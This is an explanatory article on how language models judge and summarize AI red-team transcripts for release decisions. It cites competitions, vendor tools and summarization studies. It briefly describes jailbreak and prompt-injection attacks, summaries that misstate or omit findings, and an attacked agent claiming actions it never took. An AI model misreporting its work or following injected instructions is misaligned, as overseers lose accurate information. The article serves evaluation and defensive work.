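# Using Language Models to Summarize and Rank Red-Team Findings for Decision Makers

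## How attack transcripts become a report

Red-teaming an AI system means attacking it to find out how it fails. The attackers may be people or other AI models. An attacker might ask a chatbot for malware as part of a role-play, and if the chatbot complies, the attack is called a jailbreak. An attack on an agent, a model that can read email or run commands, might hide an instruction in a web page that the agent is about to open, which is called prompt injection. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found in conversations at the hacking conference DEF CON that "AI red-teaming" had mostly come to mean testing a model through its prompts (CSET, 2024).

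Every attempted attack produces a transcript of the prompts, the replies, and any tool calls and their results. The people who decide whether to release the system, repair it or hold it back rarely have time to read transcripts, so they read a report instead. Language models now do much of the work of producing that report, from judging the attacks to writing the summary on the first page.

### More transcripts than readers

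People can grade every report when there are few of them. At Generative Red Team 2 (GRT 2), a public event at DEF CON in August 2024, 495 participants spent two days attacking OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and filed 200 reports of flaws. A panel ruled on all of them by hand. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger et al., 2024) calls each ruling "a mini-peer review". The panel did a quick check first and fully reviewed only the reports that passed, sending most back to their writers at that first check. Even so, the judges worked nonstop through the weekend, according to CSET.

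The human grading didn't follow a fixed standard either. The panel added $50 bounties for interesting single prompts partway through the first day, then withdrew them for jailbreaks that evening because too many came in. Some rulings needed a lawyer, or someone who could tell whether a chemical formula described a dangerous substance. The panel could, however, argue with the person who filed the report. One security engineer, annoyed at first by the rejections, learned from those arguments to demonstrate general failures and left with $2,350.

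*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in late 2025 in which 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, excluding duplicates. They asked for 67,634 of these to be judged, and 8,648 succeeded. Software judged them. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a language model scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether it concealed the attack. The organizers based the pass mark of 7 on experience with earlier competitions and did not tune it on this data.

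Those attackers were still people with limited time. Automated attackers remove that limit too, and *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's trained attack model finds more successful attacks than human red-teamers do.

In a hypothetical campaign of 20,000 transcripts, ten contain a severe failure. At two minutes a transcript, one person working 40-hour weeks would need almost 17 weeks to read them all, and would spend nearly all of that time on transcripts without a severe failure.

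Some vendors now offer summaries or reports of red-team results. SPLX's *Simplify Red Team Results & Speed Up Remediation* (2025) describes customers who like the automated attacks but do not know what to fix first, and offers them an AI-written overview. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, released a similar feature in January 2026. Its *AI Summary for AI Red Teaming Scans* says the executive summary "eliminates the need for manual interpretation of technical data" and helps teams choose what to repair first. *AI Red Teaming*, a product guide from the security company Dreadnode, offers PDF reports "so stakeholders can make go/no-go decisions". None of these product descriptions includes a measurement of how accurate the reports are.

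### What each step discards

The process varies by product, but it usually goes from transcript to verdict, then to a severity level, a grouping, a written summary and a decision. Each step deliberately shortens the material and loses some information as a result.

A judge, which is a language model or classifier, decides whether the attack succeeded. It typically compares the reply with the attack's goal and returns a label or a score. This result leaves out how the model failed, such as whether it hesitated, whether it added a warning, and whether its instructions would have worked. It also leaves out anything the model did wrong that the attack was not aiming at. Counting rules remove more information. In Palo Alto Networks' *AI Red Teaming using Agent Report*, the success rate excludes attacks that end in an error and counts an attack spread over several turns once, by its final attempt.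 Judges also make mistakes, and a mistaken verdict looks the same as a correct one in every later step.

The next step is to rate severity, which should reflect how much harm the failure could do. Dreadnode's *Goal Categories* shows how a product can compute this rating from the attack's harm category and the judge's score, which ranges from 0 to 1. At 0.9 or above, a leaked credential is "critical" and a biased answer is "high". Each drops one level between 0.7 and 0.89. The usual rating is "medium" between 0.5 and 0.69, "low" between 0.3 and 0.49, and "info" below 0.3.

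The score, though, measures how completely the model complied. The formula accounts for harm only through the category, which makes no difference below 0.7. A score of 0.6 is therefore rated "medium" for both a partly leaked password and a partly biased job advertisement. The formula also doesn't account for where the system will be used. Dreadnode's *Overview Dashboard* says the same score might be critical for a medical-advice model and medium for a creative-writing tool. The product leaves that correction to a human reviewer.

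The next step is to group similar findings by attack technique, harm category or disguise, often with a percentage for each group. A cell showing 100% may represent three attacks or three hundred. Human graders also group findings, which can affect whether they accept a report. The most common reason for rejection at GRT 2 was that a report demonstrated one instance of a known failure mode when the panel wanted a systematic flaw. That rule is sensible for a model whose output varies from one try to the next, but poor for catching a catastrophe that happens once in 2,000 tries.

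The written summary compresses the groups into a few paragraphs, leaving out most findings, the conditions under which they occurred, and any doubt about the verdicts. It may also be in a different language from the attacks. Palo Alto Networks, for example, keeps the attack conversations in their original script but always writes the summary in English. Judges may already have mislabeled some transcripts, and the summary can add claims that no transcript supports.

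In the last step, the person who can stop a release often decides from a less detailed report than practitioners receive. Palo Alto Networks' *AI Red Teaming Executive Reports* assigns a PDF of high-level insights to chief information and security officers, and detailed data files to practitioners. In Dreadnode's *Reports*, the person building a report can omit whole sections or filter the table of findings, but the headline figures still cover the entire project. An executive could therefore see a success rate for the whole campaign above a table of only the critical findings.

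Four terms describe what goes wrong along this path.

A summary is *faithful* if the source supports every statement in it. If an agent drafts a command that would email out a customer list but never runs it, "the agent leaked the customer list" is an unfaithful summary.

An *omission* is something in the source that the reader needed but the summary left out. Suppose the agent leaked the customer list, but only on the three-hundredth attempt and only when the attacker already had an administrator's password. The sentence "The agent leaked the customer list" is faithful, but it omits what a reader would most want to know. A summary can also leave out the worst finding of the campaign even if every sentence in it is faithful.

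*Recall* is the share of real failures that a step catches or passes on. If the judge in the invented campaign flags eight of the ten severe failures, its recall is 80%.

*Precision* is the share of flagged items that are real failures. If the judge flagged 408 transcripts to find those eight, its precision is about 2%, and somebody has to review 400 false alarms.

Losses in recall compound across stages. If the judge catches eight of ten failures and the summary mentions half of those, the decision maker learns of only four. A better summarizer cannot recover the two that the judge missed, because it never receives them.

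### Reading one published result

*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, May 2026), a case study by Dreadnode staff, has unusually full tables, so readers can follow the numbers from one step to the next. The researchers used an automated agent to attack Llama Scout, an open model from Meta, with 68 harmful goals such as writing ransomware or a robocall that sends voters to the wrong polling place. An operator described the objectives in plain language, and the agent chose the attacks, ran them, scored them and filed the results, all in about three hours.

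The red-team exercise consisted of 7,727 trials, or single attempts, grouped into 674 attacks. Each attack was one run of a technique against one goal and took about eleven and a half trials on average. The attacks yielded 573 findings. The results begin with an attack success rate of 85% and an overall risk level of "critical".

A reader would naturally take this to mean that Llama Scout gave way in 85% of the attacks. The same table has 401 full jailbreaks, which is 59.5%. The table also sorts the attacks by outcome and by severity, and the two sets of counts fit together oddly well:

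| Outcome | Attacks | Severity | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 401 | Critical | 232 |
| Partial success | 20 | High | 141 |
| | | Medium | 48 |
| *Subtotal* | *421* | *Subtotal* | *421* |
| Refusal | 253 | Low | 152 |
| | | Not among the findings | 101 |
| *Total* | *674* | *Total* | *674* |

Jailbreaks and partial successes total 421, as do the findings rated medium or higher. The remaining 253 attacks were refusals, which matches the total of 152 "low" findings and 101 attacks that produced no finding. The 152 "low" findings are therefore probably refusals that the judge scored at 0.3 or slightly higher. The totals alone can't confirm this, because they would also match if a few partial successes were rated "low" and an equal number of refusals were rated medium or higher. Still, most of the 152 are very likely refusals.

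Dreadnode's documentation defines the success rate as all findings from critical down to low, divided by total attacks, and 573 divided by 674 is 85.0%. The reported 85% is therefore a rate per attack, although 58 goals out of 68 also rounds to 85%. It includes the "low" findings, and without them it would be 62.5%.

Meta's model produced 232 critical findings in an afternoon, which is a serious problem under either count. The difference between the counts matters more when comparing two models, or one model before and after a repair. If the inference is right, a model that refused every request, but with enough hedging to score 0.3 each time, would show a success rate of 100%. Palo Alto Networks also uses "low" to mean "not vulnerable" on its scale for attempts to plant false information in an agent's memory.

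Other figures in the case study need the same care. Dheekonda and colleagues write that 34.4% of findings were critical, but the 232 critical findings are 34.4% of the 674 attacks and 40.5% of the 573 findings. They also give success rates by technique of 96%, 100% and 100%, which cannot average to the overall rate of 85% under any weighting. Dreadnode's *Analytics & Reporting* uses the same three rates in an example where each technique has ten goals, with trial counts of 254, 94 and roughly 86. Those counts divided by ten match the trials per goal in the case study, so the rates by technique may well come from a much smaller run.

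The success rate also depends on the choice of denominator. Dreadnode's *Assessments* defines it as the share of *trials* that achieved the goal, which for Llama Scout would mean dividing by 7,727. The published table does not give the number of successful trials, so readers can't calculate from it how often a single attempt succeeds. For the late-2025 competition, Dziemian and colleagues divide successes by all attempts, which gives 3.2% across the thirteen models they tested, although participants never submitted three quarters of those attempts for judging. Dividing the same 8,648 successes by submissions gives 12.8%, which is also correct.

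The calculations so far assume that the verdicts are correct. In the Llama Scout study, Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, both wrote the attacks and judged whether they had worked. Any error in how it identifies harmful content would affect both jobs. The search procedure may make this worse. The attacking software repeatedly revises a prompt to raise its score, and the evidence attached to each finding is the prompt that scored highest. Picking the highest of about eleven scores favours real failures, but it also favours replies that the judge overrated. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that automated judges can hallucinate and overestimate severity, and their product lets a reviewer correct any verdict and then updates the totals. The results table does not show how many of the 674 verdicts a person corrected.

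### The nearest controlled evidence

Readers can see faults like these because the case study includes its counts. Finding out whether the faults would mislead a decision maker would take a controlled experiment that follows attack transcripts from an AI system through a model-written report to a reader's decision. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

The closest evidence comes from ordinary network security. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 40 people eight hours each to break into a test network. Half of them had a language model, and all 20 used it to prepare their reports. In one report the model described a suspected password-reset weakness as an account takeover, though nobody had reset a password or logged in. Another report attributed stolen credentials to the wrong machine. Two participants asked the model to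 check its reports for completeness, and each time it found earlier results that it had left out.

Experts rejected 25.5% of the 411 candidate findings from the group that used a model, compared with about 19% of the 139 from the group without one, a rate calculated from the paper's averages. Some of the rejected findings were duplicates or offshoots of other findings, not false claims. The larger effect was on the reviewers, who had three times as many claims to check and had to piece together the evidence from 2,250 separate log files and other artifacts. The study bears on red-team reports only indirectly, because the target was a computer network, people and models wrote the reports together, and no one had to make a release decision from them.

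The evidence on AI red-teaming itself covers one step of the process at a time. Some studies check summaries against their sources, and others measure how often judges misread an attack or how far a model's severity ratings differ from an expert's. A few experiments give people either a summary or the full source and compare their decisions. Organizations that already use such summaries have published accounts of their experience. Much of this work used bug reports, phone calls or financial filings instead of attack transcripts.

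## Studies that check summaries against their sources

The most common way to measure faithfulness is to split a summary into single claims, check each one against the source, and report the share that the source supports. People or models can do the splitting and the checking. Nobody appears to have published a study that does this for summaries of attack transcripts. Researchers have used scientific papers, news, legal texts, hotel descriptions, and conversations between people and a chatbot, which are the closest of these to red-teaming.

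### How a summary gets its score

Suppose a red-team report contains this sentence: "In 3 of 40 attempts in Polish, the agent gave the attacker a customer's home address and phone number." The transcripts show three successes in 40 Polish attempts, but the agent only ever gave out the address. A checker might split the sentence like this:

| Claim | Do the transcripts support it? |
|---|---|
| The red team made 40 attempts in Polish | Yes |
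| Three of them succeeded | Yes |
| The agent gave out a customer's home address | Yes |
| The agent gave out a customer's phone number | No |

The source supports three of the four claims, so the sentence scores 75%. A checker that treated the address and phone number as one claim would count two supported claims out of three, or 67%. One that separated the number of attempts from the language would count four out of five, or 80%. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) had six models list the factual claims in a set of articles. GPT-4o listed an average of 22 per article, and the other five listed between 14 and 16. Faithfulness rates are therefore hard to compare unless the same model split the text into claims.

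The score also gives every claim the same weight. A wrong phone number costs as much as a wrong success rate.

Some studies measure errors per claim and others per summary, which produces very different numbers. If the source supports 95% of claims and errors are independent, a summary with 20 claims has a 64% chance of containing at least one error. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 95% figure without mentioning the 64%.

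### Where the errors fall

A model that summarizes red-team findings may receive hundreds of transcripts in one prompt. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, tested whether a document's position in a long input affects how faithfully models summarize it. They matched each summary sentence to the document that best supported it, then compared faithfulness scores by position. Without that matching, a document that the summary barely mentioned would have looked badly summarized.

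On four of the six datasets (arXiv and PubMed papers, and the multi-document sets MultiNews and MultiXScience), most models were more faithful to the first and last documents than to the middle ones. On DiverseSumm, which has ten news articles per example, the scores followed a more linear trend across document positions. The sixth dataset, SummHay, has 100 documents and about 88,000 words per example. On this dataset, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus were less faithful to the middle documents, while Gemini 1.5 Pro was more faithful to them but less faithful overall.

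Wan and colleagues then changed the position of the most important documents and had GPT-4o summarize each set again. On MultiXScience, faithfulness was 70.1% in the original order and 62.1% with the important documents in the middle. On SummHay, it was 62.7% with them at the start and 84.6% with them at the end. For arXiv papers, the order made a difference of less than one point. Putting the worst findings first is therefore not a safe rule, at least for very long inputs.

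The remedies mostly disappointed. Telling GPT-4o to focus on the first or last documents helped somewhat at those positions, but it often failed to follow an instruction to focus on the middle. Three more elaborate methods did worse than the plain prompt on every dataset:

- summarizing each document separately and merging the results
- updating a running summary one document at a time
- combining summaries made from every possible order of the documents

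The size of these effects is uncertain because MiniCheck, the automatic checker used to measure them, had a balanced accuracy of only 63% against human annotations. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faithful summaries that a checker accepts and the share of unfaithful ones that it rejects, so guessing gives 50%. A checker this weak can still reveal a pattern over many summaries if its mistakes don't depend on position.

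Some models also make more errors near the end of long summaries. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (Yang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) divided long summaries into five equal parts and scored the claims in each against the source. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the last fifth had the lowest score, or tied for it, at every source length tested. For sources of about 3,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the score fell from 0.75 in the first fifth to 0.58 in the last. Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini showed a similar decline, but Mistral 7B mostly didn't. Scores for human-written news summaries dipped in the middle and recovered, so the decline doesn't simply reflect how people organize summaries.

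Yang and colleagues suspect that as a model writes, it attends more to its own earlier sentences and less to the source. Llama's attention shifted this way and Mistral's did not. This fits their explanation, but the comparison covers only two models.

Yang and colleagues got their best result by summarizing the source in chunks and merging the results, a method that had failed for Wan and colleagues. It cut the shortfall in the last fifth from 10.3 points to 2.0. The length of the summaries may explain the difference. Most of Wan's averaged around 200 words, so merging added another round of rewriting with little benefit. Yang's ran to at least 1,400 words in this test. A long red-team report is more like Yang's summaries, and it often has its recommendations and remaining risks in the last fifth.

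### When a narrow result becomes a general one

Some summaries keep a finding but drop its limits. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles from leading scientific and medical journals. The study looked for three changes: dropping the quantity or group studied, so that a result seems to apply to a whole category; moving a result from the past tense to the present; and turning a description into a recommendation.

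A summary could change the Polish finding in all three ways. "The agent gives out customers' addresses" drops the quantity and changes the tense. "The company should not release the agent" adds a recommendation that isn't in the transcripts.

When simply asked to summarize 100 medical abstracts, Llama 3.3 70B gave a broader conclusion than the abstract's in 71 cases, ChatGPT-4o in 48, DeepSeek in 29 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 22. One trial, for example, had found that two doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama wrote that the drug was "an effective and safe treatment option" for them.

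Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models' summaries with summaries of 100 medical articles that experts wrote for NEJM Journal Watch. The experts' conclusions were not significantly broader than those of the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries. An odds ratio can make a difference sound larger than it is. If 40% of the experts' summaries had a broad conclusion, for example, 4.85 times the odds would mean that 76% of the models' summaries did. This comparison didn't include Claude, whose summaries of abstracts were not significantly broader than the originals.

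Instructing models not to introduce any inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds that a summary would draw a broad conclusion. DeepSeek's summaries drew broad conclusions more often than the original abstracts did, and the instruction widened that gap from 26 percentage points to 67. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception, as its gap fell from 11 points to 4. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

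These percentages include some mild cases. For example, changing "was associated with" to "is associated with" counts as broadening, though it would lead few readers to a worse decision. Such small changes can matter more in a red-team report, where a finding often consists mostly of the limits on when it applies.

A summary might turn "failed in 3 of 40 attempts in one language" into "the model can be made to fail". The second statement is true, so it would pass a claim-by-claim check, but readers could no longer tell whether the model failed in 3 of 40 attempts or 39, or whether it failed in one language or all of them. Broadening a finding can also make it falsely reassuring. For example, "no failures in 40 attempts" might become "the model resists this attack", although zero failures in 40 independent attempts is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 7%.

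### Who said what, and in what order

Summarizing a conversation can lead to kinds of errors that cannot occur when summarizing a news article. In *DIAL-SUMMER*, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) had annotators check 192 Llama 3.3 70B summaries of conversations between a person and an AI assistant. They found at least one hallucination, meaning an added or altered statement, in 70.3% of the summaries. The standard was strict, and most types of error, when they occurred, affected only one sentence of a summary.

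One type of error is *speaker misattribution*, which swaps the speakers. In a red-team report, it could make it look as if the model wrote malware that the attacker had pasted into the chat. Another is a *wrong turn sequence*, which puts the turns out of order. This error could confuse a model that refused and then complied under pressure with one that complied and then refused because its safeguard acted too late. The two failures may need different repairs.

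The most serious type for red-teaming is probably *viewpoint distortion*, in which a summary presents something a speaker said as a fact. In an example from Ramnath and colleagues, an assistant says it will look for a recipe, and the summary states that it began looking, although nothing in the conversation shows that it did. An agent under attack may likewise say it has deleted the backups when it has run no command, and only the record of its tool calls can show whether it did. Annotators found viewpoint distortion in 20.8% of the summaries. The 70.3% figure excludes these cases because Ramnath and colleagues consider viewpoint distortion acceptable when little is at stake.

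Statements with no basis in the conversation mostly came at the end of a summary, where the model tended to add its own comment. This agrees with Yang's result, and in this study human annotators found the errors.

### Results for models from 2026

*DIAL-SUMMER* appeared in 2026, but Llama 3.3 dates from 2024, and the summaries in the other three studies came from models of early 2025 or before. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used four automatic methods that split summaries into claims and check each one. In the main test the methods could also search the web for support. In a second test only the source counted, which is the right standard for a red-team report, since claims about what a model did have to come from the transcripts. The average scores in the second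 test, in percent, were:

| Source | Human-written summaries | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese novels | 84.3 | 78.9 | 78.2 | 77.1 |
| News articles | 81.6 | 76.3 | 75.8 | 74.5 |
| Recorded research talks | 79.8 | 74.8 | 74.3 | 73.1 |
| EU legal texts | 85.0 | 78.3 | 80.3 | 78.7 |
| Scientific papers, for lay readers | 68.9 | 75.2 | 74.8 | 75.1 |

The five models trailed the human writers by about six points on average in the first four rows. This gap is more informative than the scores, because the human summaries also lost 15 to 20 points under the same methods, and some of those penalties are probably mistakes. Human writers did worse on scientific papers because they explained the research with background knowledge that wasn't in the papers.

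The models fell further behind humans on longer sources. Other models rated the faithfulness of summaries of scientific papers on a five-point scale. Human summaries scored 0.26 points higher than the models' summaries for the shortest third of the papers and 0.57 points higher for the longest third.

Liu and colleagues also asked each of the five models to write an abstract of the researchers' own paper and preserve its quantities, then checked the results by hand. They found eight errors in the five short abstracts. GPT-5.4 named the wrong model as closest to the human writers, Claude Opus 4.6 counted eight linguistic measures instead of seven, and Qwen3.5 invented a range of scores for one method. Errors like these are hard to notice in a fluent paragraph. A similar error in a red-team report could attribute a success rate to the wrong model.

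Specific instructions helped a little. Annotators preferred the human summary for faithfulness 74% of the time when the models got only a minimal instruction, and 68% when they got detailed prompts. When the model then checked its own draft for errors, the figure fell to 64%. The contrast with Peters and Chin-Yee may come from the wording of the prompts. Liu's prompt for scientific papers specified what to keep, such as hedges, units and sample sizes, rather than just asking the models to avoid inaccuracies.

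*Faithful by Design* (2026) also found problems with numbers, in clinical-trial summaries written by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. One annotator scored 51 of the summaries from 1 to 3 on six aspects of faithfulness. Factual accuracy averaged 2.29, the second-lowest of the six, because numerical results were often imprecise or wrong. Scores were similar for all three intended audiences. The study is weak evidence because it used only one annotator.

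More capable models do not always summarize more faithfully. Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting hallucinations, published results in late 2025 for summaries of more than 7,700 articles. Its detector flagged 13.6% of the summaries by Gemini 3 Pro and over 10% of those by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only 3.3% of those by the much smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Rates were higher for technical articles and generally rose with length. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists older results from the same company, with rates of 15.85% for GPT-4o and 16.05% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but these come from a different checker and can't be used to show a trend.

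Stronger models have come out since Liu and colleagues published in June 2026. They may well make fewer errors, but Vectara's results are a reason to measure their error rates before assuming so.

### How far to trust automatic checkers

Most of these numbers depend on software that checks whether a source supports a claim. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) compared such software with human judgment on short, model-written descriptions of what makes a hotel special. For 120 descriptions, they correlated each automatic score with the share of annotators who saw an error.

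Counting the words that a description shared with its source gave a correlation of 0.63. This beat most of the more complex methods, including one that compares the overall meaning of two texts, which scored 0.12. Only a recent entailment model, trained to judge whether one text follows from another, did better, at 0.67. An older entailment model scored 0.08.

Word overlap probably works well for hotels because an invented feature, such as a river view, usually brings in new words, but it would work badly for attacks. "The agent revealed the password" and "the agent never revealed the password" share nearly all their words. Schmidtová and colleagues warn that negation can make the method give wrong results.

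In a separate test, the researchers had language models mark the exact words that were wrong. GPT-4o marked far too many and often gave nonsensical reasons. OpenAI's o3-mini marked very few, but accurately. When they told the models to be more lenient, the models marked more errors. People were not a reliable standard either. Only 24% of the crowd workers passed both attention checks, and when experts reviewed a sample of the workers' marks, they found no real error in slightly over half.

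Newer checkers still perform poorly on conversations. Given a detailed list of error types, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached balanced accuracies of 67% and 68% at detecting hallucinations in Ramnath's summaries. GPT-5 reached 78% on viewpoint distortion. GPT-5 scored 55% and Claude 52% on changes of meaning, which is close to guessing.

Letting a model rate its own summaries can also affect the results. Liu and colleagues normally excluded these ratings. When they included them, the human advantage in faithfulness over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank from 0.49 to 0.26 on the five-point scale. A red-team tool that uses the same model to write and check a report could have the same problem. Giving the checker examples of errors that people have labelled might help, as this substantially improved error detection in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*.

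Many of the most important claims in red-team reports are counts, such as "3 of 40 attempts succeeded", which no single transcript states. Summaries of a single article rarely have this difficulty. Yang's method compares each claim with one piece of the source at a time and keeps the best match. Wan and colleagues recommend a similar approach for long inputs, because the order of the documents can't affect it. A checker that works this way could reject a correct count because no single transcript supports it. A program that adds up the verdicts is a better way to check counts, although its total will be only as accurate as the verdicts.

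### A perfect score without the worst failure

Claim-by-claim checking covers only the claims a summary makes, so a summary of the 20,000 transcripts from the invented campaign could score 100% without mentioning any of the ten severe failures. Deleting a true but hard-to-verify sentence about one of those failures could even raise the score.

*A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* runs the check in the other direction, listing the claims in each article and looking for them in the summary. This detects omissions, but if every claim counts equally, rare failures hardly affect the result. If each transcript contributed the same number of claims, a summary that left out only the ten severe failures, 0.05% of the campaign's transcripts, would still score 99.95%.

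## Why rare failures drop out of summaries

The ten severe failures in the invented campaign have to get through three steps to reach a decision maker. A judge has to flag them, the grouping step has to keep them visible, and the model that writes the summary has to mention them. Suppose these steps pass on 90%, 60% and 70% of the severe failures they receive. The chance that any one severe failure reaches the report is then

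0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.378,

or about 38%. On average, the report would mention just under four of the ten.

These rates are made up. Researchers have measured how many successful attacks judges catch, but nobody appears to have published rates for grouping and writing on red-team findings. Multiplying them still shows where an improvement would help most. Raising the judge's recall from 90% to 99% lifts the overall chance only to 42%, while raising the grouping rate from 60% to 90% lifts it to 57%.

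A decision maker may not need to hear about all ten failures, as long as the report mentions at least one. If each failure is lost independently, the chance that the report mentions none is (1 − 0.378)¹⁰, or about 1%. But grouping is meant to put similar findings together, and a writer tends to mention or omit a whole group. If all ten failures are the same kind, the judge will almost certainly flag at least one. That kind then has a 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% chance of reaching the report, so the chance that the report mentions none of the ten is about 58%.

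| Kinds of severe failure | Transcripts of each kind | Chance that the report mentions none |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1% |
| 5 | 2 | 7% |
| 2 | 5 | 34% |
| 1 | 10 | 58% |

On average, just under four failures reach the report in every row. A vendor that measured only average recall would report 38% for every row, and a buyer couldn't tell a report that nearly always gives some warning from one that usually gives none.

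### Nine real failures among 209 flags

Rarity also makes the flagged pile mostly wrong, even with a good judge. Let *p* be the share of transcripts with a severe failure, *r* the judge's recall, and *f* the false-alarm rate, which is the share of the other transcripts that the judge flags anyway. Then

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

In the campaign, *p* is 10 in 20,000, or 0.05%. With 90% recall and 1% false alarms, the judge flags 9 of the 10 severe failures and about 200 of the 19,990 other transcripts. That makes about 209 flags and a precision of about 4%. At two minutes a transcript, the reading time would be:

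| False-alarm rate | Transcripts flagged | Precision | Time to read them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 29 | 31% | 1 hour |
| 1% | 209 | 4% | 7 hours |
| 5% | 1,009 | 0.9% | 34 hours |

A judge with a 1% false-alarm rate can reduce 17 weeks of reading to a day, but severe failures can still be missed if nobody spends that day reading all 209 flagged transcripts. Nine of them are real severe failures, and the other 200 are false alarms, such as refusals that quote the harmful request at length. A manager who spot-checks 20 flags at random has a 40% chance of seeing only false alarms, and could reasonably conclude that the flags are noise. A model that summarizes all 209 transcripts has a similar problem, because the false alarms may form larger and more clearly defined groups than the real failures.

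The team could make the judge stricter, but raising the threshold on the same judge usually lowers recall too, and here lower recall means missing some of only ten real failures.

### Averages and "main themes"

An average is unsuitable for this decision because rare severe failures barely change it. Suppose 1,000 of the 20,000 attacks produce minor failures, a success rate of 5.00%. Adding the ten severe failures raises the rate to 5.05%. If the team instead scores every transcript for harm from 1 to 10, giving the severe failures 10 and everything else 1, the campaign's mean is 1.0045. Neither number would change the decision, even though a 1-in-2,000 failure would occur about 500 times if attackers made a million similar attempts after release.

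Asking a model for the "main themes" also leaves out rare failures. A theme is something that recurs, so a model that omits a failure found in only nine of 209 transcripts has followed the instruction correctly. A list of themes is useful for deciding whether to repair the most common weakness, but someone deciding whether to release the system also needs to know the worst thing that happened, how it happened, and whether the red team could reproduce it.

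### What models keep from a phone call

The arithmetic shows how rare failures could disappear, but finding out what models actually leave out requires comparing summaries with their sources. *Spot the BlindSpots* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2025) is the largest such comparison for transcripts. It had 20 models summarize 2,500 real customer-service calls from 12 industries, then checked the summaries for 15 kinds of bias, such as favouring one speaker, the start of the call, or angry remarks over friendly ones.

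The BlindSpot method labels each turn in the call and each statement in the summary. GPT-4o assigns the labels for kinds of bias that depend on meaning, such as sentiment or topic, and simple rules assign those for speaker, length and position. GPT-4o's labels were 93.7% accurate against a set that people had checked. The method then compares the call with its summary using two measures. The *fidelity gap* is half the sum of the differences between the label shares, so 0 means the shares are identical. *Coverage* is the percentage of labels in the call that appear at least once in the summary.

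The fidelity gap and coverage may not reveal that a summary has left out the model's compliance, the part of an attack transcript that matters most. In an invented example, 60% of the transcript's turns are requests, 30% are refusals and 10% are compliance, while half of the summary's statements concern requests and half concern refusals. Coverage is two labels out of three, or 67%. The fidelity gap is ½ × (0.10 + 0.20 + 0.10) = 0.20, which is smaller than the average of 0.27 that Mayilvaghanan and colleagues found.

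The models did well on broad structure. Both speakers nearly always appeared in the summary (98% coverage), and so did the different parts of the call (also 98%). Specifics fared worse:

- Summaries covered only 54% of the entity types in a call, such as case numbers, product IDs and callback numbers. The range ran from 45% for GPT-4.1 nano to 71% for Claude Sonnet 4.
- Coverage was 62% for repetition, such as a customer stating the same problem again and again.
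- Coverage was 67% for the actions of the customer-service agent.

The 54% counts types of named entities, not individual ones, although the paper takes it to mean that nearly half of all named entities go missing. A summary that kept one of five account numbers would get full credit for account numbers, so the loss of individual details could be larger.

All the models over-represented negative sentiment and the early part of customer service calls, and under-represented rapport-building and directives. Omitting rapport-building does little harm in a customer service summary, but in a summary of an attack transcript it may hide the attack, since some attackers spend many turns building trust before they ask for anything harmful. Directives matter as well because a prompt injection is itself a directive, so a summary that omits them could describe the damage without its cause.

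The bias toward negative content suits a red-team report better, because the report is supposed to concentrate on what went wrong. A model that favours complaints over pleasantries may also favour a leaked password over a polite refusal, though the study didn't test this.

Models that compressed more also distorted more. Across the 20 models, compression had a correlation of 0.72 with the fidelity gap and −0.62 with coverage. The average summary was about a twenty-fourth as long as the call. If the campaign's transcripts average 500 words, a 1,000-word report would be one ten-thousandth as long as its source. The trend can't be reliably extrapolated that far, but its direction is concerning.

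Mayilvaghanan and colleagues then wrote a prompt that named the biases they had found and tried it on nine models. Coverage rose for all nine, by 3.6 points on average and by 5.9 for Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the summaries also got longer. A separate model rated overall quality from 1 to 5, and its scores for all nine models fell after the change. A team that chose its summarizer by such a rating would have rejected the more complete summaries.

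BlindSpot compares the transcript of a single call with its summary. It shows which content a model drops from that transcript, but it can't show what happens to one transcript's content when a summary has to cover thousands of others too.

### Minority views and missing speakers

Research on summarizing opinions comes closer to that competition, because the source is a set of separate texts and a few of them disagree with the rest. The problem is older than current language models. *Polarity Calibration for Opinion Summarization* (Lei et al., 2024) scored Amazon product reviews and their summaries from 0 (extremely negative) to 1 (extremely positive). Summaries by CopyCat, a model from 2020, and by other summarizers of the period were more extreme than the reviews, in the direction most of the reviews already leaned. One possible cause is that the models had learned from mostly positive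 reviews.

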